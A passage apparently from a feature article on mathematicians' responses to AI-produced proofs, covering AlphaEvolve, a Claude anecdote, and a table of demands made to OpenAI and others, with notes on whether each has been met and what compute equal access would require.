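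Yet Baker shares much of the medalists' anger. He objects that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on an internal model apparently just to beat its commercial rivals, and he fears that only people with expensive computing will be able to do research at the frontier. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, which exist whether or not anyone likes them. That comparison also supports his opponents' case, because governments could not uninvent the bomb but still agreed to restrict testing it. A company does not have to run AI on every famous problem just because AI is here to stay. Competition is a stronger reason to think resistance is futile, since if one company held back, another might announce the same theorem.

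Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University is more enthusiastic. "I am super excited about these techniques," he says in the university's *From the Lab* (2026). He worked with Google DeepMind on AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly makes small changes to a program and a scoring function selects the best versions. He and his colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in a few, and the team solved or made progress on about one problem every other day. He has also used neural networks to find previously unknown singularities in simplified fluid equations.

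In both projects, mathematicians choose the problem, see what the system is doing and check the output. This is close to the medalists' hope that AI will enhance mathematical study, so one can share his excitement and still sign their declaration. His interview appeared on 26 August, 13 days before OpenAI announced its proof. He was still looking for a Navier–Stokes singularity then, and thought that proving one genuine could take years.

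Miek Messerschmidt of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg told Allison that Claude took 30 minutes to solve a problem that had stumped him. He was relieved to leave a dead end but disconcerted by how quickly Claude had solved it.

### Which requests the companies and institutions have met

| Request | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | AGMAI | Not met |
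| Give all mathematicians equal access to the best models | AGMAI | Not met, though the Simons program includes some access and computing |
| Take time to explain methods and cite earlier work | Fields medalists | Mostly not met. OpenAI consulted advisers, but its October papers had poor attribution, and Alpöge released no written proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Disclose failures and the route to a result | Tao | Barely met. OpenAI gave the approximate number of problems it tried and the prompts for ten results |
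| Recognize the work of checking AI proofs | Caltech open letter | Partly met, through the Simons program |
| Suspend the Mathathon | Caltech open letter | Largely met, because the organizers changed its purpose and sponsors |
| Declare an AI emergency | Royal Society fellows | Not met. The society held a conference |

The companies have spent money and listened to advice, but they still decide which problems to work on, how fast to go and who may use their strongest models. Equal access would be hard to provide because mathematicians would need large computing budgets as well as the models. The $20,000 in credits that each Mathathon team was originally due to receive buys about 400 million tokens at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents used more than 300 times as many on Navier–Stokes, so a mathematician with the same model and those credits could not have repeated the search.

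The AHM's call to stop working with OpenAI relies on mathematicians' ability to withhold their expertise, which companies need to check and explain their results and to lend them credibility. But a boycott would have to be very broad to hurt the companies, because they have already hired mathematicians as strong as Tsimerman and Alpöge. Individuals and journals can do what the Leiden group asks of them without any company's consent. An editor can require authors to disclose their use of AI and explain their main ideas, and reject a paper whose authors refuse.
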